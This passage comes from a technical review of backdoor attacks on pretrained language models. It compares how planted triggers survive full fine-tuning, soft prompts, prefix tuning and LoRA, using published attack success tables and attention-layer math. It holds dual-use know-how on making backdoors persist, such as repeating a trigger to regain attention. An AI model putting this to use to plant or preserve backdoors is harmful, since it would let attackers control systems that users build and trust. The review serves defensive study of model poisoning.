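| Manual (BERT) | NOTABLE | 100% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Automatic (BERT) | BToP | 86.7% | 15.3% | 76.9% |
| Automatic (BERT) | NOTABLE | 100% | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| Continuous (RoBERTa-large) | BadPrompt | 60.2% | 49.1% | 65.9% |
| Continuous (RoBERTa-large) | NOTABLE | 99.5% | 88.0% | 99.9% |

NOTABLE has the highest rate in every comparison, though its 88.0% on BoolQ contradicts the paper's summary claim of over 90% on all datasets. The rivals' low rates are harder to interpret, because BadPrompt assumes that the victim uses the attacker's system without retraining it, but here the victim did retrain it. The continuous prompts were P-tuning prompts, and the paper does not state whether the backbone was frozen, so the last row is not reliable evidence about frozen backbones.

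Mei and colleagues attribute BToP's losses to its dependence on the attacker's own prompts. That does not fit the original BToP experiment, in which the attacker succeeded on at least 98% of inputs on every task without using the users' templates during poisoning.

The scoring could account for part of the difference. Xu and colleagues used the any-of-six rule, while Mei and colleagues count errors towards a target and do not explain how they set the target for BToP. If changing the prompt moves a BToP trigger from one label to the other, the backdoor still works but the measured success rate falls sharply. The 15.3% on BoolQ could mean that the automatic prompt disabled the backdoor, or that most of the triggered answers switched from "yes" to "no" or the reverse.

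### Whether the backdoor is in the attention mechanism

Mei and colleagues attribute NOTABLE's advantage to the backdoor's location. They say earlier attacks put the backdoor in the embeddings, where retraining easily erases it, while NOTABLE creates a shortcut between trigger and anchor in the attention mechanism of the encoder, the stack of layers above the embeddings.

They tested this by freezing one part of the backbone while planting the backdoor. With the embeddings frozen, the attack still succeeded on 99.5% to 100% of inputs from SST-2, IMDB and Twitter. With the encoder frozen, the success rates fell to 35.0%, 13.7% and 14.6%. Systems built on a clean backbone had rates of 11.2%, 18.5% and 9.2%, so freezing the encoder left the backdoor with very little effect on IMDB and Twitter.

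This is good evidence that the attacker has to change the encoder. Each encoder layer contains both attention and a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. The experiment froze both together, so it does not show whether the attacker has to change attention in particular. Freezing only the attention weights, or only the feed-forward weights, could distinguish between them, but the paper does not include such an experiment.

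An attacker can install a backdoor without changing the attention weights, as *BadEdit* (2024) shows on a different kind of model. Its attack uses 15 examples of the task to rewrite feed-forward weights in three layers of a GPT model. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer on 100% of SST-2 inputs and 99.95% of AG News inputs. Attention must still carry information from the trigger to the position where the model writes its answer. NOTABLE may or may not leave the attention weights unchanged too.

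The freezing experiment cannot explain why NOTABLE did better than BToP either, because Mei and colleagues did not repeat it with BToP. Their description of earlier attacks is also doubtful. BToP and POR fix an output vector, sometimes called an output embedding, but the encoder produces that vector. By swapping layers, Shen and colleagues had already traced POR's backdoor to layers above the input embeddings, which is also where Mei and colleagues locate their own.

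### When the user chooses different label words

Choosing label words the attacker did not expect should help the user very little against an inherited backdoor that uses predefined vectors. New words change *w* and *b*, so a trigger may lead to a different label, but the trigger still fixes *h* and the text still has no influence. In the four-number example, exchanging the output vectors and constants of the two words would make five triggers lead to "bad" instead of "good". This conclusion is an inference from how the scoring works, because Xu and colleagues used one fixed set of label words for each task.

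Attacks that tie the trigger to words are more exposed, and here there are some measurements. Mei and colleagues varied the attacker's anchors while keeping the users' label words the same:

| Anchors used by the attacker | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand only | 99.0% | 98.5% | 70.1% |
| Found by search only | 100% | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Both | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

The paper says the users' label words were chosen manually but does not list them. If they came from the same common words as the hand-picked anchors, the second row shows how well the backdoor carries over to words the attacker never trained on. The backdoor worked perfectly on one set of movie reviews but failed on about a third of inputs on another, so closeness in meaning does not reliably predict whether it will carry over. The combined list avoided this problem on all three tasks.

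*BadEdit* contains a more direct test. The attacker ties a trigger to the answer "Negative" for movie reviews and "Sports" for news, and the user then replaces that one label word with "Bad" or "Athlete". The user does not train the model and puts either no examples or a few in the prompt. With the original words, the attack succeeded on at least 99.95% of inputs in all these settings.

| Model and prompt | "Bad" for "Negative" (SST-2) | "Athlete" for "Sports" (AG News) |
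|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no examples | 61.5% | 95.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, with examples | 72.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 58.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-J, with examples | 79.2% | 93.2% |

Changing the label words lowered the attack's success rate by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with fewer than 5 when the user changed the template and kept the words, so the choice of label words mattered more than the wording around them. The backdoor still worked on more than half of the inputs in every case, though "Bad" is a fairly obvious substitute for "Negative". Examples in the prompt helped the attacker in three of the four comparisons, perhaps because they show the model that "Bad" now stands for the class previously labelled "Negative".

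A backdoor can still work with label words further from those used in training. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT models so that a trigger made them label a review "Negative". They trained the models with a single template and the label words "Negative" and "Positive", then tested them with twelve other prompts, some of which used "No" and "Yes", "bad" and "good", or "0" and "5" instead. The largest model, GPT-J with 6 billion weights, followed the trigger on more than 90% of inputs with each of the twelve prompts. It had apparently linked the trigger to the idea of a negative review, which it could express with either a number or a word.

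Most of the twelve prompts changed the template and the label words together, so the results do not show the effect of the words alone. Smaller models were less consistent, and Kandpal and colleagues conclude that backdoors in larger models are more robust to such changes. The pattern was less clear on other tasks. On AG News, for example, they changed the template and replaced "World" and "Sports" with "international" and "athletics". The success rate was 62% for a model with 1.3 billion weights, 90% for one with 2.7 billion and 59% for GPT-J.

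*BadEdit* and Kandpal's group both studied attackers who knew the task in advance and text-generating models used without further training. Further training could help a user who picks unusual label words, but it could also help the attacker. Suppose the user labels positive reviews "apple" and negative ones "river". At first, nothing links the NOTABLE trigger to either word. But the user then trains the system to answer "apple" whenever the mask vector resembles that of a positive review, and the trigger produces such a vector. The training may therefore link the trigger to "apple".

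Another result from Mei and colleagues supports this explanation, although they did not design the experiment to test it. They fine-tuned poisoned backbones without a prompt, so the systems had no label words, and tried eight triggers on SST-2, IMDB and Twitter. Each trigger succeeded on at least 98.5% of inputs. The user's training had evidently connected a signal planted through anchor words to an output that did not involve those words.

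### Several words per class and learned verbalizers

Some verbalizers use several words for each class, such as "good", "great" and "wonderful" for positive. If the system averages their scores, the formula stays linear, because averaging the scores of three words is the same as scoring one word with the average of their vectors and constants. The condition |*w*·*v*| > |*b*| still applies, with new values for *w* and *b*. If the system adds up probabilities instead, the formula is no longer linear, but the result still depends only on the mask vector, so a trigger that fixes that vector also fixes the label.

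When a verbalizer has several words per label, the success of an anchor-word attack may depend on how the system combines their scores. Suppose a trigger gives "good" a score of 5 because it is an anchor, gives the two other positive words 0, and gives all three negative words 2. Averaging the scores produces 1.7 for positive and 2 for negative, so the attack fails. Summing the words' probabilities makes it succeed, because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, which add up to about 150 for positive and 22 for negative. But a longer list is also more likely to contain an anchor or a closely related word. Neither Mei and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested verbalizers with several words per label, so the net effect of adding words is unknown.

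A learned verbalizer, also called a soft verbalizer, represents each class by a vector instead of words. The user trains the class vectors along with the rest of the system, and the verbalizer scores the classes by comparing these vectors with the mask vector, so it is in effect a classifier head placed at the blank. A predefined vector would again fall into some class, but the attacker could find out which one only by querying the system. An anchor-based trigger would lose its direct link to the label words but could regain it through training, as it seems to have done in the experiment without prompts. If the user initializes the class vectors with the output vectors of real words, which would be reasonable, the original link would exist from the start.

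Mei and colleagues left learned verbalizers to future work, saying they are used mainly for generation tasks. Their experiment without prompts is the closest substitute for a test of them, but it covers only two-class tasks in which one class is fairly clearly positive and the other negative.

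## Why a frozen backbone keeps the trigger reachable

A planted trigger controls the prediction only if the adapted backbone still responds to it, whether the system relies on label words or on a new classifier head. Soft-prompt tuning and prefix tuning leave the weights that recognise the trigger unchanged. A trained prompt can still interfere with the trigger, and in theory could block it, but training on clean data does not optimise it to do so.

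### Training that never includes the trigger

Once the user adds a trained prompt *p*, the backbone's output for a text *x* becomes *f*(*x*; θ, *p*). The attacker has already set the weights θ, and the user trains only *p*. Removing the prompt restores the attacker's exact model. The backdoor can therefore stop working only if the prompt interferes with it.

The user chooses *p* to minimise

average of loss(*f*(*x*; θ, *p*), *y*) over the clean training examples

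where *y* is the correct label. Triggered texts do not appear in this formula. Suppose two prompts classify the clean examples equally well, but one of them happens to block the trigger. Both have the same loss, so training has no reason to prefer the one that blocks it.

Full fine-tuning minimises the same average loss, so its objective does no more to counter the trigger, but it changes weights that clean and triggered texts share. A single linear layer with weight matrix *W* shows the side effect. For a clean example whose input to the layer is *x*, one step of gradient descent changes *W* by −η*gx*ᵀ, where η is the step size and *g* is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The layer's output for a triggered text with input *z* then changes by −η(*x*·*z*)*g*. If *g* is nonzero, this change is zero only when *x* and *z* are perpendicular. A triggered review is mostly an ordinary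 review, so its vectors usually overlap with those of clean reviews, and each step moves its output slightly. These changes are accidental and some cancel out, but they have more opportunity to add up with more data and more steps.

With a frozen backbone, *W* never changes, so this cannot happen. Wei and colleagues therefore call the backdoor immune to catastrophic forgetting. The weights are immune, but the attack can still fail. In one of their frozen-backbone tests, the NeuBA attack on BERT-large failed completely on the RTE task. Either the poisoning never implanted a working backdoor or the trained prompt disrupted it.

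### A prefix in one attention layer

How much a prompt can disrupt a trigger depends on what it can do to attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit for a single attention layer. At each position, the layer computes a score for every position it can draw on. Let *a*ⱼ be the exponential of the score for position *j*. The attention weight on that position is

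*A*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ / Σ*a*

where the sum runs over the whole text. The layer's output *t* is the average of the positions' value vectors, weighted by *A*ⱼ.

Now add a prefix of one vector, with an exponentiated score of *P*. The scores of the text do not change, because they depend on frozen weights and on the same inputs as before. The prefix only adds *P* to the denominator. If λ = *P* / (*P* + Σ*a*) is the share of attention that the prefix takes, the new weight on position *j* is

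*a*ⱼ / (*P* + Σ*a*) = (1 − λ)*A*ⱼ

Every position in the text loses the same fraction of its weight. If the trigger had four times the weight of another word before, it still has four times the weight. The layer's output becomes

λμ + (1 − λ)*t*

where μ is the prefix's value vector. The prefix has added a term and shrunk the rest. With several prefix vectors, the added term is a weighted average of their value vectors. Full fine-tuning is not limited in this way because it changes the matrices that compute the scores, so it can lower the trigger's score and leave the others alone.

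He, Zhou and colleagues had already described prefix tuning as this kind of mixture in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021), and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the result as a theorem, "a prefix is a gate". The *Atlas* also covers LLaMA-Adapter, a variant that computes attention to the prefix separately and adds the result to the layer's output. In this variant, the prefix does not reduce the layer's attention weights on the text, including the trigger.

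Suppose the exponentiated scores are 8 for the trigger, 2 for all the other words together and 10 for the prefix. The attention weights are then:

| Input | Trigger | Other words | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered text, no prefix | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Triggered text with prefix | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Clean text, no prefix | – | 1.00 | – |
| Clean text with prefix | – | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The prefix halves the trigger's weight, but it cuts the weight of the words in a clean text by five-sixths. Raising the prefix's score to 90 reduces the trigger's weight further, to 0.08, but leaves the words in a clean text with only 0.02.

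This holds for any numbers, provided that the prefix has the same score on both texts. The text's share of attention is Σ*a* / (*P* + Σ*a*), which grows with Σ*a*, and a trigger adds to Σ*a*. A prefix strong enough to suppress the trigger would therefore suppress ordinary reviews first. The user's training would normally penalise that, because the system needs the reviews to predict their labels. In parts of the network that the task doesn't use, a prefix could suppress the trigger without penalty, but nothing in the training would favour such a prefix.

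An attacker can also make up for lost attention by repeating the trigger. In the example, if each copy has a score of 8, two copies have a combined weight of 0.57 with the prefix in place, and six copies bring it back to 0.80.

The length of the text matters too. If a longer text's words have a combined score of 100 instead of 2, a prefix with a score of 10 takes less than a tenth of the attention and hardly affects the trigger. A prefix has little influence when it is short relative to the text, but can overwhelm the text when it is long. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) attributes the poor results of prefix tuning on modern language models to this trade-off.

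The added term could in principle counteract the trigger, even though the ratios stay fixed. A prefix of several vectors can shift the output in different directions for different texts, depending on how attention divides among those vectors. But Petrov and colleagues found that this division was nearly the same across inputs in the trained prefixes they examined. Such a prefix shifts the outputs for clean and triggered texts in much the same direction, so it does little to correct the triggered ones specifically.

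### Effects across several layers

The limit applies to one layer whose inputs are otherwise unchanged. In a deep network, the prefix in the first layer changes what the second layer receives. Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let *H* be the matrix that the second layer uses to compare two positions. With a one-vector prefix in the first layer, the score that position *i* gives to position *j* becomes, up to a constant factor,

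λᵢλⱼ μᵀ*H*μ + λⱼ(1 − λᵢ) *t*ᵢᵀ*H*μ + λᵢ(1 − λⱼ) μᵀ*Ht*ⱼ + (1 − λᵢ)(1 − λⱼ) *t*ᵢᵀ*Ht*ⱼ

The last term is a reduced version of the original score. The third term matters most for the trigger because it depends on the content at position *j*. A suitable μ can increase or decrease the attention that position receives from the rest of the text.

Suppose the prefix takes half the attention everywhere in the first layer, so each λ is 0.5. In the second layer, let the original scores be 2.08 for the trigger and 0.69 for one other word, which give 8 and 2 when exponentiated. The first two terms of the formula are the same for both words and cancel out. The last term is a quarter of the original score, or 0.52 for the trigger and 0.17 for the other word. That alone lowers the trigger's share of the attention from 0.80 to 0.59. If μᵀ*Ht*ⱼ is −8 for the trigger and 0 for the other word, the trigger's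 score falls by another 2, and its share drops to 0.16.

So a prefix can turn attention away from a trigger in later layers, but not in its own layer. It could equally turn attention toward the trigger, since a positive value of μᵀ*Ht*ⱼ would increase the trigger's share. In real networks, feed-forward layers and other components between the attention layers allow more complicated effects.

In BERT and RoBERTa, a trigger can also act through the positions of a soft prompt. In prefix tuning, the user's training fixes the prefix vectors at every layer, so they never depend on the text, whereas a soft prompt is fixed only at the input. Every position in BERT and RoBERTa can attend to every other, so after the first layer the vectors at the prompt's positions contain information about the text, including any trigger. Petrov and colleagues treat soft prompts as a special case of prefixes, which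 is correct when the model processes text only from left to right and the prompt comes first. They warn that the analysis may not hold for soft prompts placed after the text, because those would depend on it. The same reasoning suggests that, beyond the first layer, it may not hold for soft prompts anywhere in BERT or RoBERTa.

Prefix tuning can have considerable effects across the layers of larger models. Wang and colleagues compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, before and after tuning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same structure. At the eighteenth layer, similarity to the original model was 0.880 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. With LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, it was 0.998. Attention maps for individual example texts also looked clearly different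 after prefix tuning, even when they counted only attention to real words.

A prefix can therefore change a frozen backbone's behavior substantially, even more than changing its effective weights does. Unchanged weights alone don't guarantee that a trigger will survive. But Wang and colleagues studied clean models and ordinary text, and a prefix could rearrange the vectors of ordinary text while still letting a strong trigger control the output.

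### Unable to block the trigger, or not trained to

Prompt training does not change the model's weights, so it cannot remove a backdoor from them. A trained prompt might still block the trigger while the prompt is in use.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, to any precision, if the prefix is long enough. The sphere is a reasonable setting because normalisation steps in modern models put vectors on one. Each prefix vector stores a location and an output value. An input near a stored location attends mostly to that prefix vector and receives its value, so the head uses the prefix as a lookup table and interpolates between entries. This is consistent with the fixed ratios, because the construction gives the text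 itself almost no attention and the ratios within it therefore have little effect on the output.

Such a prefix could give the correct answer for triggered inputs as well as clean ones. But the proof relies on weights designed for the purpose, and Petrov and colleagues consider the version for whole sequences highly unlikely to arise in models trained on real data. The prefix may also have to be enormously long. The length they prove sufficient is proportional to ε to the power −(10 + 14*m* + 4*m*²), where ε is the permitted error and *m* is the dimension of the sphere. For *m* = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies this length by 2³⁷⁸, or about 10¹¹⁴. They acknowledge that a much shorter prefix might be enough. Li and Liang got their best results with 200 prefix vectors for summarisation and 10 for describing tables in words.

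Later work has weakened the objection about special weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that soft prompts can make even a single-layer attention network with random weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. They calculate these prompts from the target function by solving systems of linear equations, without training, so anyone using this method to block a trigger would have to know what the system should output when the trigger is present. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (2025) also proves that soft prompts on a one-layer network are universal, but shows that the number of prompt vectors needed to memorise a dataset can grow exponentially with the required precision.

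Results for pretrained models are less favourable to prompts. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained network as a statistical predictor and a prompt as evidence given to it in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. Petrov and colleagues found similar limits in small experiments. After they trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, full fine-tuning got it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning stayed at 0%.

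Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov's group trained another small model on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Without a prefix, the model had no indication of which task to perform, and its accuracy was about 25% on each. A one-vector prefix trained for a single task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and reduced it to 1% or less on the other three. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two skills the model had already learned, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but accuracy was only 1% on a new task that required counting repeated digits.

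The four-task experiment is the closest analogy to blocking a backdoor. The prefix for sorting in ascending order almost completely suppressed sorting in descending order, although the skill was still in the weights and another prefix could bring it back. A prefix might suppress the response to a trigger in the same way. But every training example of ascending order also showed the model that descending order was wrong, whereas a clean review never shows that the response to a trigger is wrong.

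If the training data did include triggered texts with correct labels, a prompt might learn to block the trigger. This would be easier if the poisoned backbone could still process the rest of a triggered text normally, because the prompt would only have to select an existing behaviour. If the attacker's training had overwritten that ability, the prompt would have to create it, which prefixes did badly in these experiments.

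Petrov and colleagues see one advantage in the limits of prefixes, because a model adapted with a prefix won't lose the skills it learned in pretraining. The same limits also protect a planted backdoor.

### Attack success as the training set grows

In *LMSanitator*, Wei and colleagues tested the forgetting argument directly. They poisoned RoBERTa-base with POR, the attack that fixes the vector at the start marker, then adapted the poisoned model to AG News's four topics with training sets of different sizes. Under fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell gradually as the training set grew, but under prompt tuning it stayed high.

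After training on 6,000 examples, the backbone's output vectors were still close to the predefined vector with prompt tuning, but far from it with fine-tuning. This matches the explanation based on frozen weights. In the prompt-tuned model, the trigger still did roughly what the attacker had trained it to do, despite the added prompt.

The vectors are weaker evidence than the success rates. Wei and colleagues displayed them with t-SNE, which plots vectors of hundreds of numbers in two dimensions. It keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. A trigger can also keep working after its output has moved away from the predefined vector, as long as the outputs for all triggered texts move to the same new place. This may partly explain why Shen and colleagues, who designed POR, needed far more than 6,000 examples to weaken most of its triggers in their own fine-tuning tests.

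The experiment also leaves open how far the result generalises, because it covers only one attack, one task and one model with about 125 million weights. Wei and colleagues describe the second method only as "prompt-tuning", a term they use both for soft prompts at the input and for prefixes at every layer. No one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison on a newer or larger model. The measurements on Qwen2.5-3B suggest a repeat would be worthwhile, because prefixes can change the internal vectors of deep models a good deal.

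### Triggers that survive when the weights change

BToP, which fixes the vector at the mask token, survived prompt-based fine-tuning. Frozen weights cannot explain this, because prompt-based fine-tuning trains the whole backbone. Xu and colleagues had expected BToP to survive because this kind of fine-tuning should change the model only slightly. In a two-class task with 16 examples per class, ten rounds of training show the model only 320 examples, including repeats.

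Xu and colleagues' experiments with clean models can check this explanation without a planted backdoor. If prompt-based fine-tuning keeps most of the original model's behaviour, it should also keep the model's accidental weaknesses. They searched a clean RoBERTa-large for error-causing strings, called AToP ("Adversarial Triggers on Prompt-based Learning"), which exploit such weaknesses.

The search used 512 examples of general text for each trigger. In each example, it masked a word near the beginning or end, to imitate common templates, and inserted a random string nearby. It then repeatedly replaced parts of the string to make the model less likely to predict the masked word. Some triggers were meant for any template, and others for templates with the blank on a particular side of the text. Many of the strings it found look like leftovers from web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay"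 and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned false associations from badly cleaned training data.

They then tested the strings on systems that users might build from the same model. For conventional fine-tuning with a classifier head, they ran a separate search for strings that changed the vector at the start marker as much as possible. Averaged over the six tasks, the attack success rates were as follows:

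| Adaptation and trigger | Three tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based, random words | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Prompt-based, AToP for any template | 29.3% | 48.4% |
| Prompt-based, AToP for one blank position | 36.0% | 49.9% |
| Conventional, random words | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Conventional, triggers found by search | 4.0% | 9.3% |

Each attack could try up to three strings per text and counted as a success if any of them worked. Under conventional fine-tuning, the highest attack success rate on any task was 14.6%, for detecting fake reviews, where random words reached 11.0%. On average, the best search beat random words by about 32 percentage points under prompt-based fine-tuning, but by only about 2 under conventional fine-tuning.

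These results fit the idea that prompt-based fine-tuning preserves the model's original responses, but they do not isolate the effect of the adaptation method. The two searches had different goals, and the one for conventional systems may have been worse at finding triggers. Xu and colleagues tried two versions of it and say only that they had not yet found a better one. Their pictures of the output vectors suggest that the rates were low because fine-tuning moved the vectors at the start marker a long way and because inserting a trigger moved them very little.

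Another difference could be the amount of training data. Xu and colleagues do not separately state how many examples the conventional systems used. On fake-news detection, those systems reached 86.2% clean accuracy, compared with 76.8% for the prompt-based ones, which would be surprising if both had learned from the same small dataset. Training the prompt-based systems on more examples did lower AToP's success rate, whereas BToP's changed little with up to 128 examples per class.

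This difference between accidental and planted triggers probably comes from how strongly they affect the model. AToP strings usually shifted the mask vector, but less than BToP triggers did. A modest change in the weights can undo a small shift, but an attacker who controls the backbone can train for a much larger shift.

The AToP results also varied widely between templates. On AG News, the best set averaged 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 38.3 points across four templates. Templates with words in them were more resistant than those that only joined the text to a blank. The five-token strings for one blank position still succeeded 41% of the time on average against systems built on BERT-large, so the strings did not depend entirely on one model. All of these systems trained the whole backbone. The argument for frozen weights implies that accidental triggers should persist at least as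 well under soft-prompt or prefix tuning, but Xu and colleagues did not test either.

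## How survival depends on what is tuned

The frozen-weights argument predicts that a backdoor will survive soft-prompt and prefix tuning better than full fine-tuning. It is less clear what to expect from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), another light method and a very common one for large models. LoRA leaves each weight matrix *W* as it is but adds a trained update, so that the layer computes with

*W* + *sBA*

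LoRA adds an update, *sBA*, to a weight matrix *W*, where *s* is a constant. If *W* is 1,024 × 1,024, then *B* is 1,024 × *r* and *A* is *r* × 1,024. With *r* = 8, the update has 16,384 trainable numbers, compared with 1,048,576 in *W*. Unlike a prompt, a LoRA update changes the model's effective weights, so it could in principle cancel the response to a trigger.

### The same backdoor under five kinds of tuning

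Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) made the best comparison in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, holding the attack fixed and varying the tuning. They poisoned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and the text-generating model LLaMA-7B, then trained the poisoned models on clean data with full fine-tuning, LoRA (*r* = 8), plain soft prompts (which the paper calls prompt-tuning), P-tuning v1 and P-tuning v2. P-tuning v1 also uses soft prompts, but a small helper network produces the prompt vectors. The soft prompts had four or five vectors each.

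These backdoors are task-specific, and an attack succeeds only if the system outputs the attacker's chosen label, so the any-of-six rule does not inflate the results. The attacker inserts the trigger into 800 to 1,500 training texts that already have the target label, so none of the poisoned examples is mislabelled. The word trigger is "mn", and the sentence trigger is "I watched this 3D movie". The syntactic trigger rewrites the text to follow a particular grammatical pattern, without adding fixed words.

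The table gives the attack success rates on SST-2 for an attacker who did not have the user's training data.

| Model and trigger | Full | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.63% | 99.70% | 98.78% | 99.30% | 98.31% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24% | 100% | 99.78% | 99.26% | 95.85% |
| BERT, syntactic | 67.88% | 79.32% | 91.32% | 88.03% | 80.78% |
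| RoBERTa, word | 13.75% | 99.74% | 100% | 99.96% | 43.78% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35% | 87.09% | 97.76% | 98.64% | 66.30% |
| RoBERTa, syntactic | 58.45% | 71.10% | 80.60% | 72.71% | 66.41% |
| LLaMA, word | 33.66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| LLaMA, syntactic | 47.19% | 70.85% | 95.05% | 87.02% | – |

Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most in every row. Although LoRA changes the effective weights, its results were much closer to those of soft prompts. The paper reports a success rate near 100% for P-tuning v2 on LLaMA in its text, but its tables contain no figures for that combination.

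However, full fine-tuning was an unreliable remedy. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, the word trigger still succeeded 98.57% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 33.66% on LLaMA and 32.78% on MPT-7B, another model of the same size. But LLaMA's rate was 99.58% on CR, a set of product reviews. When Zhao and colleagues planted a word trigger and a sentence trigger together in BERT, the attack still succeeded 94.61% of the time after full fine-tuning.

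Some of this variation may come from the training settings. Zhao and colleagues found that only the learning rate had a pronounced effect on attack success. They used rates from 0.00002 to 0.002, depending on the method, but do not list the rate for each one. A user who fine-tunes all the weights at a low learning rate may therefore keep more of the backdoor than these averages suggest.

### What the attacker knew

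The results above come from the setting that Zhao and colleagues call full task knowledge, where the attacker knows the user's task but has to poison the model on a similar dataset. If the user has SST-2, the attacker uses IMDB reviews, and if the user has CR, the attacker uses another set of movie reviews. In the other setting, full data knowledge, the attacker has the user's own training data and knows the training process, as might happen if the user outsources the training. Full task knowledge is much closer to the case of a model downloaded from a public hub, although the attacker still knows more than a task-agnostic attacker would.

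Averaged over the three triggers, the success rates on SST-2 with RoBERTa were:

| Attacker's knowledge | Full | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.2% | 86.0% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 58.8% |
| User's data | 50.5% | 99.3% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 90.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the user's data match the attacker's. This is plausible because a model that already fits the user's data has little left to learn, so tuning should change its weights or prompts less. With the sentence trigger on LLaMA, the attacker's knowledge of the user's data raised the success rate after full fine-tuning from 14.19% to 99.67%, but with the word trigger on BERT it lowered the rate from 77.63% to 45.80%.

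Some of the loss in the first setting may also have occurred before the user trained anything. A trigger learned on IMDB's long reviews may work less well on the single sentences of SST-2. Zhao and colleagues report that every attack exceeded 95% success at the poisoning stage, but they don't say whether they measured this on the attacker's dataset or the user's. This uncertainty affects the absolute rates more than the comparison of tuning methods, because all the methods started from the same poisoned model.

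### Syntactic triggers and the CoLA results

Syntactic triggers were less effective than word and sentence triggers under the lightweight tuning methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the grammatical pattern also occurs in the user's clean data. If so, syntactic triggers are an exception to the rule that clean training data never includes the trigger, and the model can learn directly from the user's correct labels that the pattern does not determine the answer.

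That can't be the whole explanation. When the attacker also knew the user's SST-2 training data, syntactic triggers succeeded 96% to nearly 100% of the time under all the light methods, even though the user's data was the same. The attacker's pattern may have transferred poorly from long reviews to short sentences.

Under full fine-tuning, the syntactic trigger did better than the other two on RoBERTa and LLaMA. This may be because rewriting a sentence can blur its meaning and cause ordinary mistakes, rather than because the backdoor was more durable. The paper reports no success rates for triggered texts on clean backbones, so the two effects cannot be separated.

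The same omission matters even more for CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. The attacker's target was label 0, which means "unacceptable" in the standard version of CoLA. Inserting "mn" or "I watched this 3D movie" into a sentence usually does make it unacceptable English, so a clean model would give the attacker's label much of the time. Word and sentence triggers succeeded at least 98.3% of the time on CoLA after full fine-tuning, but this is weaker evidence that the backdoor survived than it appears. The syntactic trigger, which should leave a grammatical sentence, succeeded only 24% of the time on BERT after full fine-tuning and 16% after LoRA. This was the only case in which full fine-tuning left a stronger backdoor than LoRA did.

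### P-tuning and P-tuning v2 under task-agnostic attacks

Wei and colleagues tested task-agnostic backdoors in the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on six classification tasks, averaging each result over three runs. They use "P-tuning" to mean soft prompts at the input with a frozen backbone. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the four models, measured by the any-of-six rule.

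| Task | P-tuning, BToP | P-tuning v2, NeuBA | P-tuning v2, POR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 100% | 11.11–100% | 99.01–100% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 99.87–99.95% | 19.72–99.53% | 92.88–100% |
| AG News (four topics) | 99.70–100% | 99.91–99.96% | 74.00–99.98% |
| Yelp-5 (star ratings) | 99.34–99.59% | 16.55–97.37% | 18.76–100% |
| Enron (spam emails) | 76.33–91.81% | 13.10–59.78% | 26.63–98.78% |
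| SMS (spam messages) | 99.85–100% | 67.09–100% | 21.62–98.83% |

The success rate was at least 99% in 20 of the 24 P-tuning cases but in only 19 of the 48 P-tuning v2 cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that P-tuning is more vulnerable.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because both the attacks and the tuning differed. Each attack suited the position its system reads (the mask marker for BToP and P-tuning, the start marker for NeuBA, POR and P-tuning v2), but the three attacks may not have been equally strong.

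The choice of attack made a large difference even when the tuning stayed the same. With P-tuning v2 on BERT-large, replacing NeuBA with POR raised the success rate from 11.11% to 99.36% on RTE and from 19.72% to 100% on BoolQ, but lowered it from 100% to 21.62% on SMS messages. NeuBA had planted a backdoor in BERT-large despite its failure on RTE, since it reached 99.96% on AG News with that model.

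The only result for BToP on a P-tuning v2 system comes from the group's experiments with evading their own detector. On RoBERTa-base and AG News, the attack's success rate was 100% at the mildest setting. This is evidence against the idea that prefixes generally block BToP, but AG News was an easy case for the attacker, since NeuBA and POR reached 99.91% and 98.10% with the same model and task.

### Low success rates that hide a working trigger

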